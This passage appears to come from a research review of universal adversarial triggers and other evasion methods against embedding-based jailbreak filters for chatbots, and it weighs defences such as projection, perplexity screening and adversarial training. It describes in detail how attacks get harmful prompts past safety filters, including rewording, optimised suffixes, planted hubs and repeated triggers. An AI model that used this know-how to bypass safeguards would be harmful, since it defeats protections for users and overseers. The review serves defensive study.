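This symmetry is a problem for approved lists. Ben-Tov and Sharif designed passages to match individual queries. On four of the five models that use cosine similarity, the average similarity between a passage and its query was above 0.95, even though each passage began with an unrelated message. An attacker who knew a single approved example could presumably make a harmful prompt match it just as closely. That would require access to the model's internals and a new search for each target, so it is a different attack from adding a universal trigger.

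Success rates for attacks on search don't carry over to safety filters, because the attacker controls different text. In search, the attacker adds texts to the stored collection and doesn't change the queries. With a safety filter, the developer normally controls the stored examples, and the attacker can change only the new text. If the examples are on a block list, the attacker also gains nothing by making a prompt resemble as many of them as possible.

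Attackers can again plant hubs if the filter collects its examples from public sources. A planted hub on a block list would cause false alarms on all kinds of harmless prompts. On an approved list, or with a "harmless" label in a voting filter, it would let harmful prompts through. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* presents a scanner for such entries. In tests on two image collections and a collection of financial questions, the scanner found 90% of the planted hubs when it flagged 0.2% of all items, and all of them when it flagged 0.4%.

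### GuardrailAgent

In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built a filter that collects its own examples. It searches a public website for jailbreak datasets, ranks them by likes and downloads, and adds their prompts to a block list, which held about 2,400 entries in the main tests. The filter scores each new prompt based on its three closest matches in the list. If the score is too low to block the prompt, a language model compares the prompt with summaries of attack methods from 30 research papers. Another component checks the chatbot's answer.

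Public datasets can contain bad entries even when nobody planted them. GuardrailAgent blocked 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. One blocked prompt asked for a one-day itinerary in Rome, and the closest "jailbreak" in the store was an innocent request for a travel plan from a public collection. Chang and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could add harmful entries.

They tested an adaptive attack on the lookup, in which a language model replaced words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms until each prompt's similarity score fell below the threshold or the attempts ran out. Of these prompts, 232 (16.1%) got past the lookup. The language model that checks for known methods caught all but 48 of them, so 3.3% of the original prompts got past both checks. Without any rewording, 6.9% had got past both.

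Chang and colleagues don't report what share of the original prompts got past the lookup, but it must have been at least 6.9%, because that share got past both checks. The rewording therefore increased the share that got past the lookup by at most a factor of 2.3.

The fall from 6.9% to 3.3% overstates the filter's strength. A sensible attacker would reword only the prompts that had failed, and would do at least as well as before. The result does support the narrower conclusion that rewording a prompt to avoid a similarity lookup doesn't hide it from a model that reads the words. Chang and colleagues suggest that the rewording may remove features that make a jailbreak work, since 1.4% of the reworded prompts got a harmful answer, compared with 4.9% of the originals.

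Synonym substitution changes each prompt differently, so it isn't a universal trigger. Chang and colleagues ran a closer test by adding fixed text to the end of every jailbreak prompt. They meant the text to confuse the language model that makes the decision, not to shift embeddings. The detection rate before the chatbot answers fell from 93.1% to 85.9% with the most effective version of the text. They attribute the drop mainly to weaker matches with the stored prompts and methods, which suggests that even text chosen for another purpose can disturb the comparison. Text chosen to shift embeddings might disturb it more, but they didn't test that.

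The extra checks also take away an embedding filter's main attraction, its speed. GuardrailAgent takes 6.8 seconds on average to check a prompt, mostly waiting for replies from a language model on another company's servers, while Ahmed and colleagues' filter takes a few hundredths of a second.

A block list's one advantage against a universal trigger is that it can learn from a single example. When GuardrailAgent started with an empty store and added each attack that only the answer check had caught, it soon detected nearly all attacks built on a fixed template. Sharing a positive trigger also makes texts more alike. With the strongest trigger for sentence-t5-base, two unrelated texts should have a similarity of about 0.88 when both carry it, compared with 0.79 when only one does. One stored example could therefore catch many other texts with the same trigger, though with some false alarms,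 until the attacker switched to a different trigger.

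## Does removing the shared direction protect the filter?

A positive trigger enlarges the component that all of a model's embeddings share, so an obvious defence is to remove that component before passing the embedding to the filter. This takes one stored vector and a little arithmetic, and it doesn't change the embedding model. However, the developer has to refit the classifier, or recompute the stored examples, on the corrected embeddings.

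Liang and colleagues proposed recentring, which subtracts the mean vector μ and rescales the result to length one:

e′ = (e − μ) / ‖e − μ‖

Ren and colleagues compared this with projection, which removes everything along the mean direction m:

e′ = (e − (e · m)m) / ‖e − (e · m)m‖

Recentring subtracts the same vector, the mean μ, from every text's embedding, while projection subtracts more from embeddings that lie closer to the mean direction. The two methods give the same result when a text's similarity to the mean direction equals ‖μ‖, the norm of the mean.

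### Both corrections on the two-axis example

In the earlier example, the first entry of a text's embedding is its similarity to the mean direction, and the second is its harmfulness. The mean vector is (0.84, 0). A trigger moves a harmful text from (0.84, 0.54) to (0.94, 0.35), which puts its harmfulness below the filter's threshold of 0.40.

| Text | Before correction | After recentring | After projection |
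|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (0.84, 0.54) | (0, 1.00) | (0, 1.00) |
| Harmful, with trigger | (0.94, 0.35) | (0.27, 0.96) | (0, 1.00) |
| Harmless, with trigger | (0.94, −0.35) | (0.27, −0.96) | (0, −1.00) |

Recentring the text with the trigger leaves (0.10, 0.35), which has a length of 0.36, and dividing by that length gives (0.27, 0.96). The trigger now lowers the harmfulness entry only from 1.00 to 0.96 with recentring, and doesn't lower the entry at all with projection. The old threshold of 0.40 corresponds to 0.40 / 0.54 = 0.74 on the new scale, so the filter blocks the text after either correction.

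Projection also prevents an error that recentring allows. Recentred training texts all have a first entry near 0, so training still hardly determines how the classifier treats other values. A filter that blocks a text when its second entry minus its first is at least 0.74 would make no errors on ordinary texts. But the text with the trigger would score 0.96 − 0.27 = 0.69, so the filter would let it through. After projection, the first entry is 0 for every text, with or without a trigger, so no filter can let a text through because of its first entry.

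### What the rescaling costs

Both corrections recover the harmfulness signal by stretching what remains of a text's embedding after the shared component is removed. For an ordinary text, the remainder has a length of 0.54, so projection stretches it about 1.9 times. The trigger shrinks the remainder to 0.35, so projection stretches it about 2.9 times.

Projection also stretches the trigger's other effects on the embedding. Suppose the trigger also shifts the text by 0.05 along a third axis, such as cookery. After projection the shift is about 0.14, compared with 0.09 for the same shift in an ordinary text. The filter's threshold has also grown 1.9 times, so relative to the threshold, the trigger's shift is about 1.5 times as large as it was before projection.

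A stronger trigger would make this worse. If it raised the similarity to the mean direction to 0.99, the remainder would have a length of only 0.14, and projection would stretch it about seven times. For a text exactly at the mean direction, projection divides zero by zero, and recentring returns the mean direction itself. Neither result contains any information about the text's subject, so the filter needs a separate rule for this case, such as blocking the text.

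Projection also discards a text's similarity to the mean direction, which can be a clue that the text contains a trigger. In sentence-t5-base, the standard deviation of this similarity across ordinary texts is at most about 0.025, so a value of 0.94 is about four standard deviations above the average. A developer could record the similarity before applying the projection.

### Subtraction alone changes almost nothing

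A linear classifier, such as logistic regression, gains nothing when the developer subtracts the mean and stops there. Its score depends on w · x + b, and

w · (e − μ) + b = w · e + (b − w · μ)

The last bracket is another constant, so the classifier can draw any boundary after the subtraction that it could draw before, using a different constant. The trigger still moves the text across that boundary. Any benefit of recentring must therefore come from the rescaling, or from how training responds to it.

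When Ren and colleagues subtracted the mean without rescaling on five models, average benchmark scores changed by −0.14 to +0.07 points.

Even with rescaling, recentring does little to ordinary texts. If every text had a similarity of exactly ‖μ‖ to the mean direction, every remainder would have the same length, and recentring would amount to one shift and one uniform stretch. A similarity of c between two texts would become

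(c − ‖μ‖²) / (1 − ‖μ‖²)

which keeps all similarities in the same order. The correction matters only for texts whose similarity to the mean direction is unusual, and a positive trigger produces exactly such texts. This makes it an attractive defence, since it should leave normal behaviour nearly alone while undoing much of the attack.

### The test against known triggers

Liang and colleagues tested recentring on sentence-t5-base with the same classifiers and pair of triggers, one positive and one negative, that had brought the AUC close to the level of random guessing. They report that recentring significantly reduced the loss of AUC for their input and output filters. The exact values appear only in a graph, so we can't calculate how many harmful texts a recentred filter would miss at a given threshold. They also write that recentring can "eradicate" the risk, but a smaller loss of AUC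 on one embedding model doesn't support such a strong claim.

Recentring nearly reverses the shrinking, but it preserves the movement along the mean direction and even increases it, from 0.10 to 0.27 in the example. If the filters had failed mainly because they treated closeness to the mean direction as a sign of safety, recentring shouldn't have helped much. Its success suggests that shrinking caused a large part of the loss on this model, unless refitting also changed how the classifiers used that direction.

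Liang and colleagues didn't report a defence test on the three larger models, including gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, where triggers reversed the ranking of harmful and harmless texts. Testing projection there would help explain the reversal. Projection should undo it if the filter scores texts near the mean direction as safe, but not if the triggers add a harmless meaning of their own.

### Why standardisation didn't work

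Standardisation treats each entry of the embedding separately. It subtracts that entry's mean over many texts and divides by its standard deviation:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Liang and colleagues at first expected removing the shared direction to protect the filter too, because it also removes the mean. When they tried it on sentence-t5-base, it gave no significant protection and sometimes lowered the AUC further. They report the opposite in the caption of their graph, but the wording closely follows their caption for recentring and is probably left over from it.

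They explain the difference between recentring and standardisation in terms of signal and noise. The signal is the part of the embedding perpendicular to the mean direction, where texts differ a lot. The noise is the trigger's movement along the mean direction, where ordinary texts hardly differ. Recentring stretches both equally, but standardisation divides the noise by a smaller standard deviation than the signal, so the noise grows more.

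In the two-axis example, suppose the standard deviations are 0.025 for the first entry and 0.54 for the second. Dividing by them changes the text with the trigger to (4.0, 0.65). The movement along the mean direction was less than a third of the harmfulness entry before the division, and is about six times that entry after it.

This explanation has two weaknesses. If recentring doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio, the ratio can't explain why recentring does better than no correction. Also, in a real embedding the mean direction isn't one of the entries. Sentence-t5-base spreads a total variance of 0.29 over 768 entries, so each has a typical standard deviation of about 0.02. That is no larger than the upper limit of 0.025 along the mean direction, so dividing by the standard deviation needn't stretch the noise more than the signal.

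A simpler explanation follows from the argument about subtraction. Standardisation shifts and stretches each entry of the embedding by fixed amounts, the same for every text. A linear classifier can offset these changes by adjusting its constant and weights, so it can draw the same boundaries as before. Standardisation also doesn't normally rescale each embedding to length one, so the shrinking remains. In the example, the harmfulness entry falls from 1.00 to 0.65, below the equivalent threshold of 0.74. Rescaling each embedding to length one after standardising it would test this explanation.

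### Results on ordinary benchmarks

A developer also needs to know whether the correction makes the filter worse at its normal work. Ren and colleagues applied recentring and projection to 38 embedding models from 15 organisations and tested each on more than 600 tasks, none involving triggers, from a large multilingual benchmark.

They counted a model as gaining on a type of task if its average change was more than twice the standard error, and as losing if it was that far below zero. With projection, the results were:

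| Type of task | Number of tasks | Models that gained | No clear change | Models that lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 323 | 29 | 9 | 0 |
| Retrieval | 182 | 22 | 12 | 4 |
| Other | 119 | 12 | 26 | 0 |

Chance alone would produce about one gain among 38 models under this rule, so 29 is a clear result. But the rule is somewhat lenient because it treats the tasks as independent. Many of the classification tasks come from the same few collections of legal contracts, and a model that gains on one task probably gains on others from the same collection.

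The classification result is the most relevant to filters. One of the benchmark's classification tasks uses ToxicChat, the dataset on which Galinkin and Sablotny's filter missed most jailbreaks. With projection, one of the 38 models gained 10.4 points on this task, and none lost 10 points or more.

The retrieval gains depend heavily on five models from Snowflake, which account for about four fifths of the combined effect by one of Ren and colleagues' measures. Sentence-t5-base, the only model on which anyone has tested the defence against triggers, is one of the four models that got worse at retrieval. It got worse with recentring too. The loss was consistent but tiny, averaging about 1% of the standard deviation of its scores across tasks.

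Classification gains were stronger in models with a larger mean norm. The correlation between the mean norm and the strength of the gain (the average change divided by its standard error) was 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.86. Ren and colleagues warn that their choice of models favoured large mean norms, so the count of 29 comes from models that were likely to benefit. They haven't tested on new models whether a mean norm above 0.5 predicts a gain.

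The gains were also small. Ren and colleagues compared several corrections on five models, using 333 to 462 tasks for each. The table shows the average change in points.

| Model | Mean norm | Subtraction only | Recentring | Projection | Full whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.07 | +0.59 | +0.62 | −5.18 |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 0.76 | −0.14 | +0.40 | +0.69 | −0.64 |
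| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.04 | +0.22 | +0.23 | −1.79 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.59 | −0.01 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.70 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | 0.00 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.64 |

Removing a randomly chosen direction instead of the mean direction changed the scores by at most 0.03 points, so the choice of direction matters.

It is less clear whether the shared direction harmed classification. Standard logistic regression penalises large weights, which limits the classifier when the differences between text embeddings are small. Recentring and projection multiply those differences by about 1.9 at a mean norm of 0.85, but by only 1.02 at 0.19. If the benchmark's classifiers use such a penalty, this scaling alone could produce gains that grow with the mean norm. It would also explain why subtraction without rescaling had no effect. Multiplying the original embeddings by a constant would show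 how much of the gain comes from scaling, but Ren and colleagues don't report trying it.

### Full whitening goes too far

Whitening subtracts the mean, finds the directions along which texts vary, and divides the component along each by its standard deviation, so that all directions vary equally. Ren and colleagues whitened the embeddings and then rescaled each to length one. Scores fell in all five models, by 0.64 to 5.18 points, and the researchers advise against using full whitening by default.

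Whitening probably causes the loss by magnifying noise, because it gives directions with almost no variation the same weight as those that carry most of the meaning. The loss also fits Mickus and colleagues' argument that classifiers need some unevenness in the embeddings.

Nobody seems to have tested whitening against triggers. Liang and colleagues' explanation about noise applies better to whitening than to standardisation, because whitening stretches the directions in which ordinary texts vary least. If a trigger moves a text by 0.05 units along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.005, whitening enlarges that movement to 10 units. Whitening could easily make a filter more vulnerable.

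Ren and colleagues also tried methods between the two extremes, subtracting the mean and then removing the one to three directions of greatest remaining variation. Removing one direction gave results within 0.18 points of projection's on every model. Removing two was slightly better than projection for the two models with the largest mean norms, but worse or no better for two of the others.

### Whose mean should the developer subtract?

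Ren and colleagues give a mathematical reason to prefer projection to recentring. They split the error in the estimated mean into a part along the true mean direction and a part perpendicular to it. Recentring leaves both parts in the corrected embedding. Projection cancels the parallel part, to a first approximation, because it removes everything along the mean direction regardless of the mean's estimated length. As predicted, projection beat recentring on retrieval in 35 of the 38 models, but on classification in only 23.

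Sampling error can hardly be the cause, though, because with 100,000 sentences and a mean norm of 0.84, the typical error has a length of about 0.002. A bigger source of error is that Ren and colleagues averaged Wikipedia sentences, while the benchmark contains many other kinds of text with somewhat different means. Averaging more Wikipedia sentences wouldn't fix this mismatch. The advantage of projection was most striking in one model with a mean norm of 0.34, where recentring clearly harmed retrieval and projection clearly improved it.

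A developer should estimate the mean from texts in exactly the form that the filter will receive, because a mismatch can make either correction fail. In multilingual-e5-large-instruct, for example, a classification instruction rotates the mean direction by 30°. If a developer embeds prompts with that instruction but corrects them with the mean of plain texts, a shared vector of length 0.46 remains before rescaling. After rescaling, the mean embedding has a norm of about 0.77, so the embeddings still share a strong direction that a trigger can exploit. Ren and colleagues didn't rerun projection using a mean estimated with the instruction.

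### Filters that use stored examples

Subtraction alone helps a filter that compares texts with stored examples, because rescaling changes only an embedding's length, which cosine similarity ignores. The filter's thresholds have to change, however. The table applies the formula for ordinary texts to the average similarities that Liang and colleagues measured. The average for unrelated texts becomes 0 in every model.

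| Model | Unrelated texts, before | Rewordings, before | Rewordings, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-base | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| jina-embeddings-v2-base-en | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The five models look very different before correction but almost the same afterwards. This comparison relies on estimates from rounded averages, but it suggests that one threshold could work for several corrected models.

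The correction should also stop positive triggers from getting texts past filters that use approved lists. If the strongest positive trigger for sentence-t5-base moves a text straight towards the mean direction, either recentring or projection would return the text's average similarity to unrelated texts to 0. Its similarity to a rewording would be about 0.83 after recentring and 0.86 after projection.

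### Negative triggers can survive

A negative trigger can work without moving a text along the mean direction, and neither correction can undo such a trigger. In the earlier example with three axes, the trigger moved the harmful text from (0.84, 0.54, 0) to (0.84, 0.34, 0.42). Both corrections turn this into (0, 0.63, 0.78). The harmfulness entry is 15% below the threshold both before correction (0.34 against 0.40) and after it (0.63 against 0.74).

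The same holds for stored examples. In sentence-t5-base, the strongest longer negative trigger lowers a text's similarity to its rewording from 0.96 to 0.85. If the text keeps its similarity to the mean direction, the corrected similarity falls from 0.86 to 0.48, because the correction changes the scale without reordering the matches.

Some negative triggers do move texts away from the mean direction, and projection should partly undo their effect. The most extreme one that Liang and colleagues found lowers a text's similarity to its rewording to 0.34 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. It also lowers the text's average similarity to all other texts from 0.81 to 0.14. Based on these averages, the similarity to the rewording should be about 0.46 after projection, compared with an average of 0 for unrelated texts. That is well below the normal 0.84, but a match would again stand out from a typical unrelated text.

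Liang and colleagues tested the defence against one positive and one negative trigger, but their written account doesn't give separate results for each. If recentring helped against both, the negative trigger probably moved texts at least partly along the mean direction.

A trigger that brings texts together may pull them in a direction other than the mean direction. Sticky tokens in nomic-embed-text-v1 seem to pull texts towards a point whose similarity to the mean direction is at most about 0.71, so at least about half of that point's squared length lies in other directions. Projecting out the mean direction would keep this part and stretch it, so the texts would still end up near one another.

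### An attacker who knows about the correction

Liang and colleagues tested recentring only against triggers they had found on uncorrected embeddings, not against an adaptive attack. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), faulty evaluations have repeatedly led researchers to overestimate new defences, and a test against attacks chosen before the defence existed is easy to pass.

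An attacker who knew about the correction would look for strings that work on the corrected embeddings. The correction makes this harder. A model's mean norm limits how similar, on average, a string can make a text to all others, and a well-matched correction brings the mean norm close to 0. The attacker can no longer find a useful target just by averaging a hundred ordinary texts.

A filter corrected by recentring or projection still classifies texts using a weight vector w. A string that moves most texts towards the harmless side of w would be a universal trigger whether or not the embeddings share a direction. To find one, an attacker would need access to the filter's scores or a similar filter to practise on. That is an obstacle, though a smaller one for filters built on public models and datasets. No published study appears to have measured how often such a search succeeds against corrected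 filters.

### A related defence inside the model

The closest later test, *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), removes a single direction from every token vector in a text before the model averages them. This direction accounts for most of the vectors' total squared length and, unlike the mean direction, is different for each text. The method then combines the tokens with an extra attention step and trains the whole model on its task as usual.

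They tested the method against three automatic attacks that replace words or introduce typing errors until the classifier changes its answer. These attacks query the defended model as they go, so the test is harder than one that reuses old triggers, but they alter each text separately, so they aren't universal. The table shows the percentage of film reviews that each model classified correctly as positive or negative.

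| Model | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 92.1 | 6.3 | 30.4 | 13.8 |
| BERT, with the defence | 90.9 | 30.4 | 47.2 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5, ordinary training | 93.5 | 5.7 | 34.7 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5, one direction removed | 91.4 | 9.1 | 34.3 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5, three directions removed | 91.2 | 13.2 | 39.8 | 21.9 |

The defence helped BERT, an older language model, a lot, but each attack still brought its accuracy below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. On Qwen2.5, removing one direction made almost no difference, and removing three gave modest gains. Wang and colleagues suggest that in larger generative models the effect of an attack extends over several directions, so removing one isn't enough. If that is right, results from an older model like sentence-t5-base may not hold for newer embedding models built from large generative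 models, such as gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct.

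## Which other defences have been proposed, and how well were they tested?

Recentring and projection correct an embedding after the model has computed it. Before that step, a developer can also clean the vocabulary, screen the incoming text or retrain the model. After it, they can add a second filter that doesn't use embeddings. Few published tests of these defences used an adaptive attack, and even fewer used a universal trigger.

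### Cleaning and auditing the vocabulary

Liang and colleagues propose keeping noisy tokens, such as misspellings, scraps of markup and rare foreign words, out of the vocabulary. For an existing model, the developer could reset those tokens' vectors to either the average of all token vectors or the vector of the placeholder for unknown words, and then train the model a little further. They report no test of either idea.

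Cleaning would solve only part of the problem, because several of the strongest triggers are ordinary English words and others are start and end markers, all of which an English model needs. A simpler remedy for the markers is for the filter to treat them as plain characters whenever they appear in a user's text, so that only the developer's software can insert real ones.

Removing a word from the vocabulary doesn't stop anyone from typing it. The tokenizer would split it into smaller pieces, which might have the same effect. If the token's vector is reset to the average instead, the token could conceivably pull texts towards what they have in common, as a positive trigger does.

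Defenders can audit a model for triggers before an attacker finds them, by adding each token in the vocabulary to a sample of texts and recording what changes. Liang and colleagues needed 16 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to check all 32,100 tokens of sentence-t5-base this way. Two faster methods found the same best tokens in 13 and 72 seconds. An audit can therefore be quick, but an attacker can run the same search on any public model.

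An audit can find triggers but can't show that none exist. The same vocabulary allows about a billion pairs of tokens, and checking them all at the slower speed would take the same processor about 59 years. The audit should also record the change in the filter's score, since a change in similarity predicts the verdict only indirectly. Its results are most useful for choosing between embedding models and building a test set. Blocking every text that contains a known trigger works only for tokens that honest users never type.

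### Screening for improbable or repeated text

In 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain and colleagues) and *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas) proposed using perplexity to detect attacks. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the text's tokens had a typical probability of 1 in 20. The method suits optimised suffixes, which are often gibberish and therefore hard to predict.

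*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a perplexity filter with more than a dozen other safeguards. The filter let through every prompt from five of the six kinds of jailbreak. It raised hardly any false alarms, blocking 0.6% of ordinary instructions and none of the harmless prompts in three other collections, although Liang and colleagues write that checks for suspicious patterns tend to raise them.

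The exception was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that swaps the tokens of a suffix until a chatbot complies. Only 4% of the GCG prompts passed the perplexity filter when the protected chatbot was Vicuna, an older model, but 62% passed when it was Llama 3. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it shows that a filter can catch most of the suffixes made for one chatbot and miss most of those made for another. None of these attacks was designed to evade a perplexity filter.

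A short trigger made of common words is hard to detect by perplexity, which is averaged over the whole text. Suppose a request of 100 tokens has a perplexity of 20, and an attacker adds three words, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 in its position. The perplexity rises only to about 24. In a ten-token request with the same initial perplexity, it would rise to about 84, but short harmless prompts, such as a product code or a list of names, can score that high too. Measuring perplexity over a few tokens at a time would make the trigger stand out, but unusual names and serial numbers would stand out too.

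Repeating a trigger can make it harder to spot this way. When a word keeps recurring, a language model soon assigns a high probability to another copy, so extra copies can lower the average. Counting repeated tokens would catch this, but it would also flag song lyrics, tables and computer logs, and an attacker could alternate between several triggers. Ahmed and colleagues include a check for repeated punctuation and bracketed noise in their filter. The check leaves the noise in the text, and they give no separate result for it.

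Another part of their preprocessing, which decodes Base64, did help. Base64 turns text into seemingly random letters and digits. The filter caught 7 of 100 encoded harmful prompts without decoding and all 100 with it. The developer can reverse this encoding exactly, which isn't possible for a trigger made of ordinary words.

An attacker can also search for triggers that look natural. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, against a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They used the search method of Wallace and colleagues, but allowed only common grammatical patterns and penalised high perplexity. Their best natural-sounding trigger lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 89% to 12%, compared with 9% for a trigger found without these limits. The limits therefore weakened the attack only slightly, at least on this small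 dataset, but the researchers didn't test whether a perplexity filter would catch the triggers.

### Training the model on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked texts to a model's training data so that the model learns to resist them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tried it on dense retrievers, rerankers and reward models in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. The dense retriever is the closest of these to an embedding filter. A reranker reads a query and a passage together and scores the match. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use those scores to train the chatbot.

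Three of the attacks edit a text step by step to raise its score. One makes crude changes, such as typos and shuffled words. Another, HotFlip, uses the model's gradients to swap tokens, so it needs access to the model's internals. The third uses another language model to suggest more readable swaps. An attack on the retriever succeeded only if it made an irrelevant passage rank first in a collection of 8.8 million.

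The remaining attacks insert text. Sentence injection puts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage or a good answer and succeeds if the score rises at all. Query injection puts the user's query into an irrelevant passage and succeeds if that passage then ranks first.

To train against crude edits, HotFlip swaps or injected sentences, Tamber and colleagues made an altered copy of each training text and penalised the model whenever the copy outscored the original:

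loss = ordinary loss + w · max(0, score of altered copy − score of original)²

The weight w sets the strength of the training. Training against query injection penalises the model when an irrelevant passage containing the query outscores a relevant one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) training shifts the token vectors slightly in a direction that increases the model's error, then trains the model on the result. Paraphrase training teaches the model to give rewordings similar scores. The combined version uses every method except paraphrase training.

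The table shows the retriever's results at medium strength. The first three columns give the average number of edits an attack needed, with failed attacks counted at the maximum allowed. Higher numbers are safer. The next two columns give success rates, and the last gives an average score for ordinary search quality.

| Training | Crude edits | HotFlip | Readable swaps | Sentence injection | Query injection | Search quality |
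|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.7 | 16.2 | 33.9 | 31.2% | 4.3% | 57.0 |
| Crude edits | 161 | 20.3 | 38.5 | 29.5% | 3.5% | 57.4 |
| HotFlip | 66.4 | 18.4 | 35.2 | 30.2% | 3.7% | 56.8 |
| PGD | 80.2 | 17.4 | 36.2 | 28.2% | 4.0% | 58.1 |
| Injection | 63.8 | 16.0 | 33.9 | 10.2% | 1.7% | 57.0 |
| Paraphrases | 62.0 | 16.1 | 34.1 | 29.6% | 3.9% | 57.3 |
| Combined | 163 | 24.2 | 44.0 | 10.4% | 1.3% | 57.7 |

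The embedding model, which matters most for these filters, was the easiest to attack and benefited least from the training. HotFlip and the readable swaps still succeeded against it every time, whatever the training, and combined training only raised the number of edits HotFlip needed from 16 to 24. The other two models gained much more. For the reranker, the average number of edits HotFlip needed rose from 62 to 151, and its success rate fell from 97.9% to 94.5%. For the reward model, the average rose from 94 to 272, and the success rate fell from 95.3% to 64.7%.

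Resistance to one kind of edit carried over to others. In the retriever, stronger training on crude edits went with greater resistance to HotFlip (rank correlation 0.87) and to readable swaps (0.68). These correlations measure how consistently resistance improved, not by how much. At medium strength, training on crude edits raised HotFlip's average number of edits by only about four.

Resistance to edits carried over poorly to inserted text. In the reranker, training on crude edits slightly raised the success rate of sentence injection, from 21.1% to 23.0%. Injection training also made HotFlip easier, reducing the average number of edits it needed from 62 to 52. In the reward model, however, injection training made HotFlip harder, raising that average from 94 to 142.

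Injection training is the most relevant defence because a universal trigger is also inserted text. But Tamber and colleagues drew their injected sentences at random from Wikipedia and a collection of web passages. The fall from 31.2% to 10.2% therefore shows that the retriever learned to discount irrelevant sentences, but not how it would handle a string selected for its effect.

The editing attacks were adaptive, because each searched against the trained model it was attacking. They also started a new search for each text, so the study contains no universal trigger. Tamber and colleagues also tested the attack with less computation, a check that applies to any defence. Under the weaker attack, training on crude edits seemed to reduce the success rate by much more than it really did.

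Combined training did little or no harm to ordinary accuracy. It raised the retriever's average score by 0.7 points and the reranker's by 0.9, and lowered the reward model's by 0.4. The larger drawback is the retraining itself, which took about 20 hours for the retriever on an H100, a more recent data-centre processor than the A100. A developer who rents an embedding model from another company can't retrain it at all.

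That developer can still refit the classifier on embeddings of texts with known triggers. The reversed rankings on gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct show that such embeddings can carry information about harm, which a classifier could in principle learn to use. The triggers should go into both harmful and harmless training texts, because otherwise the classifier may learn to block texts that contain a common word. Liang and colleagues don't report trying this.

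### Retraining against universal triggers

Arockiaraj and colleagues retrained a film-review classifier to resist universal triggers. In each round, they generated triggers against the current version of the classifier and added them to the training reviews. After 100 rounds, accuracy on negative reviews with a trigger had risen from 3% to 49%. This was the best result of three settings, and came from training only on reviews with triggers. Keeping the original reviews in the training data gave 33%. Their abstract reports a rise from 12% to 48%, but the 12% appears to come from a separate experiment with natural-sounding triggers.

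According to the paper, the attacked test reviews carried triggers from Wallace and colleagues' method instead of the natural-sounding ones. The test was adaptive if the researchers made new triggers for the final classifier, as their round-by-round procedure suggests. The triggers still led the classifier to misjudge half of the negative reviews.

Accuracy without triggers also rose, from 82% to 84%, but the defence may still have increased errors on positive reviews. The published accuracies all fit a test set of 428 reviews, the number of negative reviews in the dataset's development set, which suggests that only negative reviews were tested. A classifier that labelled more reviews negative would improve on both measures while misclassifying more positive reviews, and in a safety filter those errors would be false alarms.

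### Adding a filter of another kind

A trigger that shifts an embedding has no obvious reason to fool a language model that reads the words, and GuardrailAgent's second check caught most of the reworded prompts that its similarity lookup missed. SelfGrader, the filter that Zhang and colleagues built, would be a candidate for such a second check. It asks a language model to grade a prompt from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, and separately for harmlessness. Instead of reading the model's answer, it uses the probabilities of the possible grades to calculate an average grade for each question. The final score is

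½ × harmfulness + ½ × (100 − harmlessness)

and SelfGrader blocks the prompt if this exceeds 50.

With Llama 3 as the grader, SelfGrader let through an average of 2.5% of jailbreak prompts across the six kinds of attack. It wrongly blocked 1.9% of harmless prompts on average, and 6.3% of those chosen because they sound harmful. The choice of grader matters a lot. With Vicuna, on a coarser scale of 0 to 9, SelfGrader let through an average of 18.5% of jailbreaks, and 55% of those written by hand.

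Zhang and colleagues also tested suffixes that they optimised against the filters themselves. SelfDefend, like Llama Guard, uses a language model. For each filter, the researchers searched for a suffix that made its language model more likely to produce the token meaning "allow", then added the suffix to 1,000 handwritten jailbreaks. The table shows how many prompts passed.

| Filter | Original prompts | With the optimised suffix |
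|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| SelfDefend | 26.0% | 29.2% |
| SelfGrader | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The suffixes made the prompts less likely to pass two of the three filters, including SelfGrader, and barely helped against the third. Because the attack failed even against weak filters, SelfGrader's result of zero doesn't show that it is a strong one.

The search also had the wrong goal for SelfGrader. Zhang and colleagues looked for suffixes that favour the grade 0, which means "safe" in the harmfulness question but "extremely dangerous" in the harmlessness question. A suffix that produced 0 for both would give a final score of 50, exactly on the threshold, and any higher harmfulness grade would get the prompt blocked. They suggest that SelfGrader's long grading instructions diluted the suffixes, which would mean that the search didn't run against the complete filter. The test was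 meant to be adaptive, but it provides little evidence about how SelfGrader would perform against an attacker who targets the final score.

Attacks that rewrite the whole prompt did better. In tests on 100 harmful requests, 20% got past SelfGrader when rewritten by one automatic method, 5% with another and none with a third. According to the main text, these attacks used feedback from both the chatbot and the filter, but an appendix mentions only the chatbot, so it isn't clear how far they adapted to SelfGrader.

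Filters that use language models can also have universal triggers. Liang and colleagues cite *PRP* (2024), which attacked such filters by adding a fixed string to the chatbot's answers. An attacker facing both an embedding filter and a language-model filter could try to put a trigger string for each in one text. None of these papers tests the two filters together against such an attack.

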